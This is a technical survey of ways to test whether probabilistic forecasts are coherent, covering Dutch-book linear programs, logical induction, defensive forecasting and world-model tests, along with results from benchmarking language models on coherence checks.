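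Levin's tests give each outcome a score that averages at most 1 if the distribution is correct. A score of 1,000 or more would then have a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, so it is strong evidence against the distribution. The universal test's score is at least a fixed fraction of any other test's score. The trading firm has a similar guarantee, apart from the $2.

The universal test covers every statistical flaw that a program could eventually confirm, but no program can compute its exact score, only estimates that rise towards it. An auditor could eventually learn that the score was above 1,000, but could never be sure that a lower estimate would stay below 1,000.

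Levin also proved a counterpart to the fixed-point result: for any test, there is a distribution under which no outcome scores above 1. Applied to the universal test, this gives a "neutral" distribution that no sequence can refute. According to Vovk, Gács proved that, with his definition of a test, no program can compute a neutral distribution, or even approximate one with estimates that only rise or only fall. In logical induction, the trading firm plays the role of the universal test and MarketMaker plays the role of the neutral distribution, but a program can compute both because every trader has a time limit.

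Betting provides another way to define these tests. *Defensive forecasting* cites Ville's 1939 theorem that if an event has a probability below 1 in 1,000, some betting strategy turns $1 into more than $1,000 whenever the event happens, without ever risking debt. The capital of someone who bets at fair odds is called a martingale.

Ville's strategies need not be computable. If an auditor allows only computable strategies, no computable strategy includes them all. Given any computable strategy for betting on a sequence of bits, a program can work out each bet in advance and choose the bit so that the strategy never gains. A second computable strategy can run the same program to predict every bit and double its money each time.

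The same argument shows that no polynomial-time strategy includes all the others. A slower program can include them all by listing programs with time limits and adding their bets together, as the trading firm does. This method doesn't work for computable strategies in general, because no program can list exactly the programs that always finish.

| Class of tests | What it covers | Can a program compute one test that includes them all? |
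|---|---|---|
| Martin-Löf tests | Flaws that a program can eventually confirm | Only through estimates that rise towards the score |
| Computable martingales | Patterns in a sequence that a program can bet on | No |
| Polynomial-time martingales | Patterns in a sequence that an efficient program can bet on | Yes, but not in polynomial time |
| Efficient traders | Errors in the prices of logically related sentences | Yes, but not in polynomial time |

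Solomonoff induction, a related theory of prediction, mixes all computable predictors, but the mixture itself is uncomputable. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor's prices approach a limit that gives every finite bit string at least a fixed fraction of the probability this mixture gives it.

Traders can also detect partial patterns, which a mixture of complete predictors can miss. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) gives the example of a sequence in which every second bit copies the one before it and the other bits follow no known rule. A trader can bet on the copies and ignore the rest, but a complete predictor must assign a probability to every bit. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) cites a proof by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that a predictor can fail to learn such patterns even if it gives every sequence at least a fixed fraction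 of the probability that each computable predictor gives it.

Kosoy adapted the logical-inductor method to solve this problem, and proved that for any list of gamblers, even an infinite one, there is a forecaster against which no gambler with a finite budget can make an infinite profit. The proof doesn't address how much computation the forecaster would need.

### Defensive forecasting

Kosoy notes that similar ideas had appeared in a simpler setting in defensive forecasting, a game between a Forecaster and a Skeptic that Vovk, Takemura and Shafer developed in 2005 for one yes-or-no event at a time. To get useful forecasts, they write a law of probability, such as the law of large numbers, as a continuous betting strategy that makes the Skeptic rich if the forecasts violate the law. The Forecaster can always keep that strategy from gaining, so the forecasts obey the law.

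Takemura extended the result from yes-or-no events to a much wider range of outcomes. If the betting strategy is discontinuous, the forecaster can choose its forecast at random. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* showed that blurring the strategy's bets slightly reduces this case to the continuous one. For a yes-or-no event, the forecaster never needs to randomize between more than two forecasts.

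Finding a single probability is much faster than MarketMaker's search. The forecaster can start with the range from 0 to 1 and repeatedly halve it, each time keeping a half that contains the answer. Ten steps locate the answer to within 0.001. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (2025) derives simple, near-optimal algorithms from this method for several prediction problems.

*Defensive forecasting* includes a small experiment with a strategy that tests calibration, meaning that events forecast at about 70% should happen about 70% of the time. On 1,000 random bits, the forecasts almost matched those from a standard formula based on the frequency of ones so far. They fell fairly quickly over the next 1,000 bits, which were all zeros, then rose again over 1,000 ones, with a pause around 50%. The forecasts were chosen only to avoid losing bets, without any model of how the bits arose.

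Defensive forecasting covers only the strategies that its user chooses to include. If those strategies are computable, so are the forecasts, but a narrow choice of strategies can produce useless forecasts. Suppose the only strategy tests whether the forecasts match the outcomes on average. The forecaster can pass by announcing 100% whenever past events have happened more often than it forecast, and 0% whenever they have happened less often. The sum of its forecasts then stays within 1 of the number of events that happen, however long it continues, but the forecasts are no help in predicting any single event. A narrow set of coherence checks has the same weakness. A model that answers 50% to every question will pass any check that compares statements only with their negations.

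## Complete coherence tests for a finite set of answers

A single calculation can search for every Dutch book against a fixed list of answers, which covers every coherence check on them. Andrews proposed using this calculation to evaluate language models. The trading firm is exhaustive in a different sense, since it covers every efficient betting strategy.

### The best Dutch book as a linear program

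The auditor first lists the possible outcomes, each of which makes every statement in the linked query set either true or false. Let p<sub>i</sub> be the model's probability for statement *i*, and let M<sub>ij</sub> be 1 if that statement is true in outcome *j* and 0 if it is false. A bettor buys b<sub>i</sub> tickets on statement *i*, where a negative number means selling. The calculation looks for the bets with the largest guaranteed gain:

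L(p) = max<sub>b</sub> min<sub>j</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> b<sub>i</sub>(M<sub>ij</sub> − p<sub>i</sub>), where |b<sub>1</sub>| + … + |b<sub>n</sub>| ≤ 1

The sum is the bettor's gain in outcome *j*, the minimum is the gain in the worst outcome, and the maximum is taken over all allowed bets. Without the limit on the total stake, a bettor with a guaranteed profit could increase it indefinitely by scaling up the bets. L(p) is never negative, because the bettor can decline to bet, and it is positive exactly when a Dutch book exists. It is therefore an arbitrage metric, which measures incoherence by the profit a bettor could guarantee. The auditor can compute it with a standard linear program that finds the largest *t* for which some allowed set of bets gains at least *t* in every outcome.

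Andrews and Sarkar give an example from their tests on stock returns, which they measured in units of each stock's recent standard deviation. A model gave a 40.00% chance that the next day's return would lie between −1 and 0, and a 38.33% chance that it would lie between 0 and 1. It gave 81.67% to the whole range from −1 to 1, although the two parts add up to only 78.33%. The best bettor buys a third of a ticket on each part and sells a third of a ticket on the whole range.

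| Return | Gain on "−1 to 0" | Gain on "0 to 1" | Gain on "−1 to 1" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between −1 and 0 | 0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | 0.0111 |
| Between 0 and 1 | −0.1333 | 0.2056 | −0.0611 | 0.0111 |
| Anywhere else | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | 0.2722 | 0.0111 |

No other bets can guarantee more. Raising the first two answers by 0.0111 and lowering the third by the same amount makes them coherent, so some distribution gives every bet at the new prices an average gain of zero. Each model price differs from the new one by 0.0111, and the bettor stakes at most one ticket in total, so the average gain at the model's prices is at most 0.0111. The gain in the worst outcome can't exceed this average.

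By the same reasoning, L(p) for any set of answers is the smallest number *d* such that changing each answer by at most *d* can make them all coherent. Dragonevskiy credits this result to earlier work by Schervish and colleagues and by De Bona and Finger, and adds that replacing incoherent answers with the nearest coherent ones (in straight-line distance) reduces their total squared error in every possible outcome. In the stock example, the reduction is about 0.0004 whatever the stock does.

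### Why a pass is complete

If L(p) is zero, some probability distribution produces all the answers, so they satisfy every rule that all distributions satisfy. As Andrews argues, a model that passes this test therefore cannot fail any other coherence test of the same answers. He proposes similar complete tests for preferences.

The auditor also doesn't have to guess where a fault might be. In the stock example, the program picked out the three answers that conflicted most from a set of 14. The set had one question for every combination of the four basic ranges, leaving out the combination with no ranges and the one with all four.

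Adding a question can raise L(p) but never lower it, because the bettor can ignore the new ticket. A model therefore shouldn't get credit for a lower score on a shorter list. The auditor must also allow for rounding. Andrews and Sarkar asked for four decimal places, so rounding could account for a profit of at most 0.00005.

The program can include different wordings of one question as separate statements that are true in the same outcomes. If a model answers 60% to one wording and 70% to another, the bettor buys half a ticket at the first price, sells half at the second, and gains 5 cents. Andrews counts such differences as faults but recommends giving the model one role, such as weather forecaster, for the whole set. It is less clear that answers from different roles should agree.

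### Conditional answers, ranges and updates

Some answers are conditional, such as a 30% chance that a match goes ahead if it rains. The program can include this as a linear constraint that the probability of "rain and a match" must be 0.3 times the probability of rain.

The program can pass conditional probabilities that contradict each other. *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities* (Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues, 1999) illustrates this with two conditional probabilities of one third. Suppose a model says that if it rains, the match has a one-third chance of going ahead and a one-third chance of not going ahead. These should add up to 1, but a distribution in which it never rains satisfies both constraints, so the program passes the answers. De Finetti's own standard for conditional bets is stricter and rejects these answers. An auditor can apply it by solving a sequence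 of linear programs that separately check conditions, such as rain, that the first solution gave a probability of zero.

A model may also give a range, such as 60% to 70%. The program then looks for a distribution that fits every range, again without an answer key. This test is easier to pass, and a model that answers "0% to 100%" to every question always passes.

Another complete test checks how a model changes its answers when it receives new information. *Measuring Coherence in Predictive Models* (2026) compares a model's present probabilities with the average of the probabilities it would give after each possible piece of news, weighted by how likely the model says that news is. Suppose a model gives rain tomorrow a 60% chance, and gives a clear sky and a cloudy sky tonight a 50% chance each. It lowers its rain forecast to 20% if the auditor reports a clear sky and raises it to 80% if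 the auditor reports clouds. The average of those two forecasts is 50%, so the present answer is 10 points too high.

If the gap is *D*, a bettor who trades both before and after the news can guarantee a profit of D/(1 + D) of the model's starting money, here one eleventh. No other set of bets on these questions guarantees more. The model's guaranteed loss is zero exactly when the update is coherent, so this loss is a complete test of the update's coherence.

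### Faults that only the whole set reveals

Checks on small groups of answers cannot safely replace the full program, even when each statement involves only two things, because they can fail completely on a ring of statements.

Suppose ten committee members each vote yes or no, and a model assigns probabilities to ten statements about their votes. The first nine statements are that member 1 votes the same way as member 2, member 2 the same way as member 3, and so on up to member 10. The last is that member 10 votes differently from member 1. The model gives each statement a probability of 95%.

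At most nine of the ten statements can be true. If the first nine are true, everyone votes the same way, so the tenth member agrees with the first and the last statement is false. A bettor who sells one ticket on each statement takes in $9.50 and pays out at most $9, gaining at least 50 cents.

Yet any nine of the answers are coherent. Leaving out one statement cuts the ring into a chain. Starting at one end, we can choose each member's vote in turn to make the next statement either true or false. So one pattern of votes makes all nine statements true, and another makes all nine false. If the first pattern has probability 95% and the second has probability 5%, each of the nine statements has probability 95%. Smaller groups are coherent for the same reason.

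The argument applies to a ring of any size *n*, where at most *n* − 1 statements can be true but any *n* − 1 answers of 95% are coherent together. (With more than 20 statements, answers of 95% are coherent for the whole ring too, so only higher probabilities make it incoherent.) Checking groups only up to a fixed size will therefore miss some incoherent rings.

With a total stake of one ticket, the bettor sells a tenth of a ticket on each statement and gains 5 cents. No bet with this stake can do better, because lowering all ten answers to 90% makes them coherent. Each statement is the only false one in some pattern of votes, and giving these ten patterns equal probability makes each statement 90% likely.

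Dragonevskiy describes tests on limited groups of statements as a ladder. Allowing a bettor to use more statements never lowers the score, which reaches L(p) once the bettor can use all of them. On this ring, the score stays at zero for groups of up to nine statements and then rises to 0.05.

An auditor could instead write down every inequality that coherent answers must satisfy. Hansen and colleagues trace this approach to the logician George Boole, who called the inequalities "conditions of possible experience". For A, B and "A and B", there are only four: the probability of "A and B" can't be negative, can't exceed that of A or that of B, and can't be less than P(A) + P(B) − 1. Answers that satisfy all four pass any other coherence check.

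Such lists of inequalities quickly become long. The votes must change an even number of times in one trip around the table, so half of the 1,024 patterns of true and false statements are impossible. Each of the 512 impossible patterns gives a separate inequality involving all ten answers. The linear program checks all these inequalities without listing them.

### The cost of checking every outcome

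The program takes time polynomial in the number of statements and outcomes. This is manageable for one day's stock return, which has four outcomes, one for each basic range. Four days have 256 outcomes, and ten votes have 1,024. But the number of outcomes doubles with each unrelated yes-or-no proposition, so listing them all soon becomes impossible.

Computer scientists call the general problem probabilistic satisfiability. Boole posed it in 1854, and Nils Nilsson brought it to the attention of AI researchers in 1986. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that it is NP-complete even when each statement involves at most two basic propositions. Without probabilities, checking whether such statements can all be true together takes only polynomial time.

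Their proof turns a colouring puzzle into a question about coherence. The same construction works for an exam timetable with three time slots. Suppose a model makes these claims:

- Each exam has a one-third chance of being in each slot.
- No exam is in two slots.
- Two exams that share a student are never in the same slot.

For each exam, the three probabilities add up to 1 and the slots can't overlap, so any outcome with positive probability must put every exam in exactly one slot, without clashes. Conversely, if a timetable has no clashes, rotating its slots gives two more, and choosing each of the three with probability 1/3 reproduces all the model's answers. The answers are therefore coherent exactly when a timetable without clashes exists, and deciding whether one exists is NP-complete.

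The difficulty comes from loops in how statements connect propositions. Georgakopoulos and colleagues found a polynomial-time method for two-proposition statements that form no loops, and for some simple arrangements with loops. An auditor who writes the questions can choose links that keep the check fast, but a set without loops can't reveal faults like the one in the ring.

If *m* answers are coherent, an auditor can also prove it by giving a distribution over at most *m* + 1 outcomes that reproduces them all. For 300 answers, this takes at most 301 outcomes, however many are possible, though finding them is hard.

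### Column generation

The usual remedy is column generation, which starts with a few outcomes and adds others only when they matter. (The name comes from the table of M<sub>ij</sub> values, where each outcome is a column.) In terms of bets, each round has two steps:

1. Find the best bets against the outcomes on the current list.
2. Search all possible outcomes for the one in which those bets do worst. If it is worse than anything on the list, add it and start again. Otherwise, stop.

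A puzzle in Finger and De Bona's *Probabilistic Satisfiability* gives a small example. Three friends, here called Ann, Ben and Carl, have a regular table at a bar, and on every night at least two of them are there. Each claims to go on only 60% of nights. The first outcome to consider is the one in which only Ann and Ben are present.

| Outcome added to the list | Best bets against the list | Guaranteed gain on the list | Worst gain on any possible night |
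|---|---|---|---|
| Ann and Ben | Sell one ticket on Carl | $0.60 | −$0.40, when Carl is there |
| Ann and Carl | Buy one ticket on Ann | $0.40 | −$0.60, when Ann is away |
| Ben and Carl | Buy a third of a ticket on each friend | $0.067 | $0.067 |

In the third round, the last two columns agree, so no other outcome would leave the bettor worse off, and the search stops. The three claims are incoherent, with L(p) about 0.067. The method found this without adding the night when all three friends are present. In a large problem, it can leave out almost all the outcomes.

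The last two columns also bound L(p) before the search ends. L(p) is at most the gain on the current list and at least the worst gain on any possible night. An auditor who runs out of time can report both bounds, and as soon as the worst gain is positive, the bettor has a Dutch book.

Column generation still requires finding the worst outcome, which is NP-hard. Finding it means choosing which propositions are true so as to maximise the total weight of the true statements. Hansen and colleagues use quick approximate searches for most rounds, but they need a slower exact search at least once to confirm that answers are incoherent or that bounds are the best possible.

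This works even when a set has too many possible outcomes to list. *Column Generation Methods for Probabilistic Logic* (1991) solved problems with up to 140 propositions and 300 statements, and by 1999 Hansen and colleagues had reported solutions with up to 500 statements. Finger and De Bona used a satisfiability solver to search for outcomes. Their method took 0.76 seconds to find a coherent solution to a problem with 400 propositions, 400 logical constraints and 50 stated probabilities. It took 29.4 seconds to prove that a problem with 200 propositions, 800 constraints and 100 probabilities had no coherent solution. They chose both problems away from the region where random examples are hardest, so an auditor's own set may be harder.

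### Testing for a known structure

Another family of tests checks whether a model has learned a particular set of rules. Vafa, Chen and colleagues developed these tests in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) for networks that produce sequences, such as driving directions or game moves. "World model" here means the map or board implied by those sequences.

The tests apply when the true rules form a deterministic finite automaton, which has finitely many states and specifies which moves are legal in each state and which state each move leads to. For driving directions, a state combines the current intersection and the destination, and a move is the next turn.

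The tests rely on the Myhill-Nerode theorem from the theory of formal languages. In the smallest automaton for a set of rules, two sequences lead to the same state exactly when the same continuations are legal after both. A network can therefore err by treating two sequences differently when they lead to the same state, or by failing to distinguish sequences that lead to different states.

Checking only the next move can miss both. Vafa and colleagues prove that a network has recovered the automaton if and only if it allows exactly the legal next moves after every legal sequence. A perfect score over all sequences would therefore be conclusive, but a nearly perfect score can be weak evidence. In their example, players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a network that ignores the board and gives every column equal probability will suggest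 a legal move in more than 99% of states.

A small L(p) means that small changes to the answers would make them coherent. By contrast, a network can have a low rate of illegal moves even when its map is far from right, so Vafa and colleagues score networks on the shortest continuations that separate two states, however long those are.

Three networks were trained on taxi routes in Manhattan, using a street map with 4,580 intersections. One learned from shortest routes, another from shortest routes with simulated traffic, and the third from random walks. All three suggested a legal next turn almost 100% of the time.

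| Training routes | Same state treated alike | Separating continuations recognised | Valid routes with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest with traffic | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 50% | 100% | 100% |

In the last column, a random legal turn replaced the network's choice 10% of the time. Without detours, at least 96% of each network's routes were valid. The two networks with the worst scores on the new tests also failed when they had to leave their usual routes. Even the map reconstructed from the random-walk network's directions included streets with impossible orientations.

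The results for the board game Othello were similar. A network trained on synthetic games treated two move sequences leading to the same position alike 98% of the time, while one trained on championship games almost never did. With 10% detours, 97% of the synthetic-trained network's games were valid, compared with 5% of the championship-trained network's. Vafa and colleagues also tested language models of the time on seating puzzles. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle but treated equivalent sets of clues alike in only 21% of cases.

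These tests are exhaustive in principle, but there are far too many continuations to check them all, so Vafa and colleagues sampled 30 for each pair of routes. A single mismatch proves that the network treats the two routes differently, but even if all 30 match, the network may still treat them differently on a continuation that wasn't sampled. The scores also depend on how much probability a move needs before it counts as allowed. Lowering that threshold from 1% to one in a million raised the random-walk network's same-state score to 99%, but the network then recognised only 11% of separating continuations.

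The tests also require the auditor to know the true automaton, so they can't be used for most questions about the world. Andrews and Sarkar cite a 2025 successor by Vafa, Chang and colleagues that looks for world models by examining a network's inductive bias, the kinds of patterns it tends to learn from new data.

### Data, structures and strategies

Each of these approaches is exhaustive over something different.

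| Test | What it exhausts | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear program | Every coherence check on one set of answers | The logical links between the statements | Faults in answers to other questions |
| Automaton tests | Every pair of states in one structure | The complete rules of that structure | Errors outside the structure or the sample |
| Logical induction criterion | Every efficient betting strategy, over endless days | A deductive process | Any finite number of errors |

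Andrews notes that his test and logical induction rest on the same principle, that coherent probabilities can't be exploited for profit. But passing one doesn't imply passing the other. Prices that keep swinging between 40 and 60 cents can pass the linear program every day, even though a trader could profit by buying at 40 and selling at 60. A logical inductor can also fail the linear program on any particular day.

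An efficient trader can write out a ring of *n* statements on day *n*, add up their prices, and sell all of them in proportion to the amount, if any, by which the total exceeds *n* − 1. This trader catches large errors in rings of every size because its programmer knew the pattern. When statements are linked in arbitrary ways, no known efficient method finds every Dutch book, so efficient traders may miss some Dutch books that the linear program would find with enough time.

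If column generation can handle a finite set of answers, an auditor therefore gains nothing by limiting the bettor's computation. Bounded traders are useful when the set is too large to search, or when the auditor wants a rule that applies to questions nobody has asked yet.

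## How language models fare on coherence checks

Most researchers who test language models for coherence write a short list of rules that probabilities must obey, then measure how badly a model's answers break each one. Each rule works like a bounded trader that compares a few statements and bets when it detects one kind of error. These tests are less general than the trading firm.

### Ten fixed checks

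In 2023, Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 one-sentence forecasting questions and found that the models broke even simple rules, such as the one for negation. The researchers scored each rule differently, which made the results hard to compare or add up. In 2024, Paleka and colleagues extended the method to ten rules and scored them on a common scale.

| Check | What the answers must satisfy |
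|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) is the same in any wording |
| Consequence | If A implies B, P(A) is at most P(B) |
| And | P(A and B) is at most P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 |
| Or | P(A or B) is at least P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B) |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B but not A) |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) |
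| Double conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × (1 − P(B)) |

The test starts with base questions about real events. Paleka and colleagues took 242 from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and used a language model to write others from news articles. They included 1,000 of the generated questions in the main comparison. All the base questions had known outcomes and concerned events after the tested models' training data ended.

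GPT-4o then turned the base questions into sets of logically linked questions, for example by writing "A and B" and "A or B" for a pair. Random pairs produce strange questions, such as whether SpaceX will be worth $200 billion given that Sri Lanka's rice production grows by 40%. A model therefore rated 2,000 combinations for relevance, and the researchers kept the 200 most relevant for each check. Another model call rejected sets with faulty logic, because a "negation" that isn't quite the opposite of the original could make a coherent forecaster look incoherent.

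Each forecaster answered every question in a separate query, and a program scored the answers. Most forecasters received 5,000 question sets, 500 for each check.

### The arbitrage metric

A check needs a score as well as a rule, because no model's answers fit together exactly. The same model might give a candidate 48% on one run and 50% on the next. Paleka and colleagues use an arbitrage metric in which the bettor trades with a logarithmic market maker. This market maker starts with the model's probability as its price, lets the bettor move the price, and pays according to how far it moved. A bettor who moves a statement's price from 0.5 to 0.6 gains log 0.6 − log 0.5 dollars if the statement is true, which is about 18 cents. If it is false, the bettor loses log 0.5 − log 0.4 dollars, or about 22 cents. (The logarithms are natural.)

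The score V is the largest profit the bettor can guarantee by choosing new prices for all the statements in a set. Suppose a model gives a statement probability *a* and its negation probability *b*. The bettor's best new prices add up to 1 and earn the same profit whether the statement is true or false. Solving for them gives

V(a, b) = −2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

If *a* and *b* add up to 1, the two square roots are *a* and 1 − *a*, so V is zero. For answers of 0.5 and 0.6, the bettor moves the first price to about 0.45 and the second to about 0.55. If the statement is true, the bettor loses 10.65 cents on the first move and gains 11.66 on the second. If it is false, the bettor gains 9.62 cents and loses 8.61. The profit is about one cent either way, so V(0.5, 0.6) ≈ 0.01. Paleka and colleagues used 0.01 as the threshold for failing a check.

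This metric is stricter near 0 and 1. Answers of 0.89 and 0.01 also miss the correct total by 0.1, but they score about 0.057. The linear program's L(p) is 0.05 for both pairs, and most of the scores that Fluri and colleagues used would also be equal for both. The stricter treatment makes sense if small probabilities matter, because the 0.89 implies an 11% chance for the negation while the other answer gives it 1%, which is a large disagreement about a rare event.

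Paleka and colleagues also computed a "frequentist" score, based on a hypothetical forecaster who simulates the future many times and reports how often each event occurs. The score measures how far the model's answers are from any that such a forecaster would be likely to report.

### Coherence and accuracy in 2024

OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, failed the negation check on 58% of the sets built from scraped questions and 52% of those built from news. Andrews cites another 2024 study, by Zhu and Griffiths, that found systematic incoherence in several families of language models.

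Paleka and colleagues compared the arbitrage scores with Brier scores to find out whether incoherent forecasters are also inaccurate. The Brier score of a forecast *f* is (f − o)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't, so lower is better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In the table, a positive correlation means that the forecasters with larger violations also tended to have worse Brier scores.

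| Check | Scraped sets that o1-mini failed | Correlation with Brier score, scraped questions | Correlation with Brier score, news questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double conditional | 30% | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 41% | 0.92 | 0.71 |
| But | 60% | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| And | 24% | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| Consequence | 27% | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrase | 56% | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| And-or | 65% | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Expected evidence | 47% | 0.20 | −0.11 |
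| Or | 48% | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| Negation | 58% | 0.60 | −0.36 |

The conditional check looks like an excellent stand-in for accuracy, and the negation check's correlation with accuracy changes sign between the two sets of questions, but both results come from few forecasters. Paleka and colleagues used eight language models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, and left out any forecaster that did worse than always saying 50%. Even with a dozen independent forecasters, a measured correlation of −0.36 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.3, and one of 0.92 with a true value from about 0.73 to 0.98. The 0.92 is also the highest of twenty correlations, so it is probably partly due to luck. Forecasters built on the same model aren't independent, which makes the real uncertainty larger.

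Better models may also be more coherent and more accurate for separate reasons. The forecasters' error rates on MMLU, a general exam for language models, had a correlation with their Brier scores of 0.55 on the scraped questions and 0.38 on the news questions. The correlations were only slightly higher for the arbitrage scores on all ten checks together, at 0.62 and 0.49, but reached 0.85 and 0.66 for the frequentist scores. Coherence therefore carried some information about accuracy in this group, but a correlation across forecasters doesn't show whether making a particular model more coherent would make it more accurate.

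### Repairing the answers

Paleka and colleagues tested a program called ArbitrageForecaster. Given a question, it generates the related questions needed for a check and collects a model's answers. It treats the answers as prices, calculates how the best bettor would move them, and returns the new price of the original question as its forecast.

Applying the program once doesn't make the forecasts coherent. Suppose a model gives a question 50%, a paraphrase of it 60%, and a paraphrase of the paraphrase 70%. For the original question, the program averages the first two answers and returns about 55%. For the paraphrase, it averages the second and third and returns about 65%. The two forecasts still differ, so the program can be applied again to its own output, which takes more computation each time. The researchers did this up to four times with GPT-4o mini.

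Forecasts became more coherent on the checks used for the repair, especially negation. They didn't reliably become more accurate or more coherent on other checks.

The lack of better accuracy is compatible with the fact that moving a set of incoherent answers to the nearest coherent ones always reduces their total squared error. That guarantee covers the whole set, so individual answers can get worse. If a model answers 90% to one wording and 30% to another, and the event happens, moving both to 60% lowers the total squared error from 0.50 to 0.32 but makes the first answer worse. The guaranteed gains are also small. For answers of 50% and 60% to a question and its negation, the squared error falls by an average of 0.0025 per answer, which is hard to detect when Brier scores are around 0.2.

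Dragonevskiy got mixed results from a similar repair on a small model. Moving the model's answers to the nearest coherent ones raised accuracy from 53% to 61% on pairs of statements and their negations, but lowered it from 50% to 47% on pairs of paraphrases. Andrews describes a forecasting system by Alur and colleagues (2025) in which a supervisor agent instead uses judgment to reconcile conflicting forecasts of the same event.

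### How an empty forecaster passes

A forecaster that assigns 50% to everything passes seven of the ten checks, even though its forecasts carry no information. Paleka and colleagues mention negation, paraphrase and expected evidence. The other four are consequence, "and", "or" and "and-or". For example, when A and B each have a probability of 50%, the "and" check requires the probability of "A and B" to be from 0 to 50%, so 50% just passes.

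A forecaster that always answers 50% fails only the "but", conditional and double conditional checks. The conditional check, for instance, would require 50% × 50% to equal 50%. On the news questions, these three checks correlated most strongly with accuracy, possibly because cautious models that stay near 50% do well on most of the other checks without being good forecasters. This might also explain why the negation check correlated so poorly with accuracy on those questions, though with so few forecasters that result could be chance.

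A fixed bank of ten checks amounts to ten traders, each testing for one pattern. The bank can catch many unplanned errors when used for measurement, but a model trained against it can improve its score by shifting its errors into known gaps between the checks. Paleka and colleagues warn about this and suggest using an adversary to generate new checks that the model is likely to fail.

### Models in 2026

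Andrews and Sarkar used the linear program to catch incoherence that fixed checks can miss. They gave fifteen models the past 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and asked for the chances that the next return would fall in various ranges, asking each question in a separate session. The models included Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

None of the models tested was coherent. The most coherent was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from August 2025. Betting against its answers gave an average guaranteed profit of 0.002 per unit staked, compared with 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the least coherent. On average, making the answers coherent would require changes of up to 0.2 percentage points for GPT-OSS-120B and up to 20 percentage points for Mistral Small 3.2.

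The models differed far less in accuracy than in coherence, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216. The rankings by coherence and accuracy still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in coherence and 32 in accuracy. An auditor with a limited number of questions can therefore distinguish models much more clearly by coherence, though it measures something different from accuracy. The accuracy figures also call for caution, because several models had training data from after the test period and might have seen the results.

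The remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B, which early trials had suggested was unusually coherent. The guaranteed profit from betting against its probabilities rose when the questions had more logical links. In one comparison, each set had eight questions, four about one stock alone and four about two stocks together. In half the sets, the two-stock questions covered all the ways a single event could happen, so their probabilities had to add up to that event's probability. In the other half, the two-stock questions were spread over different events. The guaranteed profit was 0.001 higher for the linked sets, and 0.002 higher in a similar comparison over two days.

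Small changes to the prompt mattered as well:

- A table of how often past returns had fallen in each range made the answers more coherent, but instructions to count those returns and use the proportions as a starting point made them much less coherent.
- The company's name and a recent headline each reduced coherence, although both gave the model more information.
- A note that the user's phone battery was at 70% reduced coherence, and so did a note that the user had drunk coffee that morning. Some irrelevant notes increased the guaranteed profit about tenfold.
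- When the model saw all 14 questions in a single query, the profit fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce.

The last result confirms that an auditor has to ask the questions separately. The model can produce coherent answers when given the whole set of questions, but it doesn't work out the related answers when given only one. Random variation explains little of this difference, since 95% of the model's answers were identical across five runs.

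Andrews and Sarkar also asked for forecasts of a single day's return two, five and ten years ahead. The profits were between 0.007 and 0.008, more than three times the profit on next-day forecasts. Nobody can score the long-range forecasts for accuracy yet.

Dragonevskiy found that small models make their largest errors when the format of a question changes. Within one format, four models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters had median scores below 0.025. But the same proposition could get very different probabilities as a yes-or-no question in Russian and a true-or-false question in English. The average guaranteed profit between these two formats was 0.15 for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, and 0.064 for Qwen2.5-7B. Qwen2.5-7B was consistent about capital cities, with a median score of zero. On comparisons of mountain heights and river lengths, where it was least confident, its median scores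 were 0.43 and 0.48, close to the maximum of 0.5 for a pair of answers.

### Why ordinary training doesn't remove the errors

Dragonevskiy argues that learning to imitate text can produce this kind of incoherence. Suppose half the authors in the training data believe a claim and half reject it. The believers write 70% of the formal text about it, and the others write 70% of the informal text. A network that imitates this data perfectly will give the claim a probability of 70% in a formal context and 30% in an informal one. A bettor can then buy a ticket on the claim for 30 cents, sell one for 70 cents, and keep the 40-cent difference.

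More data wouldn't help, because the network already predicts the text as well as possible. Style is evidence of who is writing in the training data, but when a user asks a question, it isn't evidence of whether the claim is true. The training objective never compares answers to the same question asked in different styles.

Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly in *Position* that standard training can't directly penalise a contradiction between two outputs, because it scores each output separately. They propose adding a term to the training objective that scores groups of related outputs together.

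### Training on outcomes

Another approach is to train models to forecast well and hope that coherence follows. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on about 52,000 questions generated from news, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister, and 2,000 yes-or-no questions. The training rewarded correct answers and well-judged confidence, but not coherence. They then tested the model on questions that Paleka and colleagues had written about events up to 2028.

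| Check | Average arbitrage score before training | After training | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| And | 0.016 | 0.004 | −75% |
| Consequence | 0.010 | 0.003 | −67% |
| Paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.020 | −33% |
| Conditional | 0.039 | 0.033 | −15% |
| Negation | 0.043 | 0.063 | +46% |
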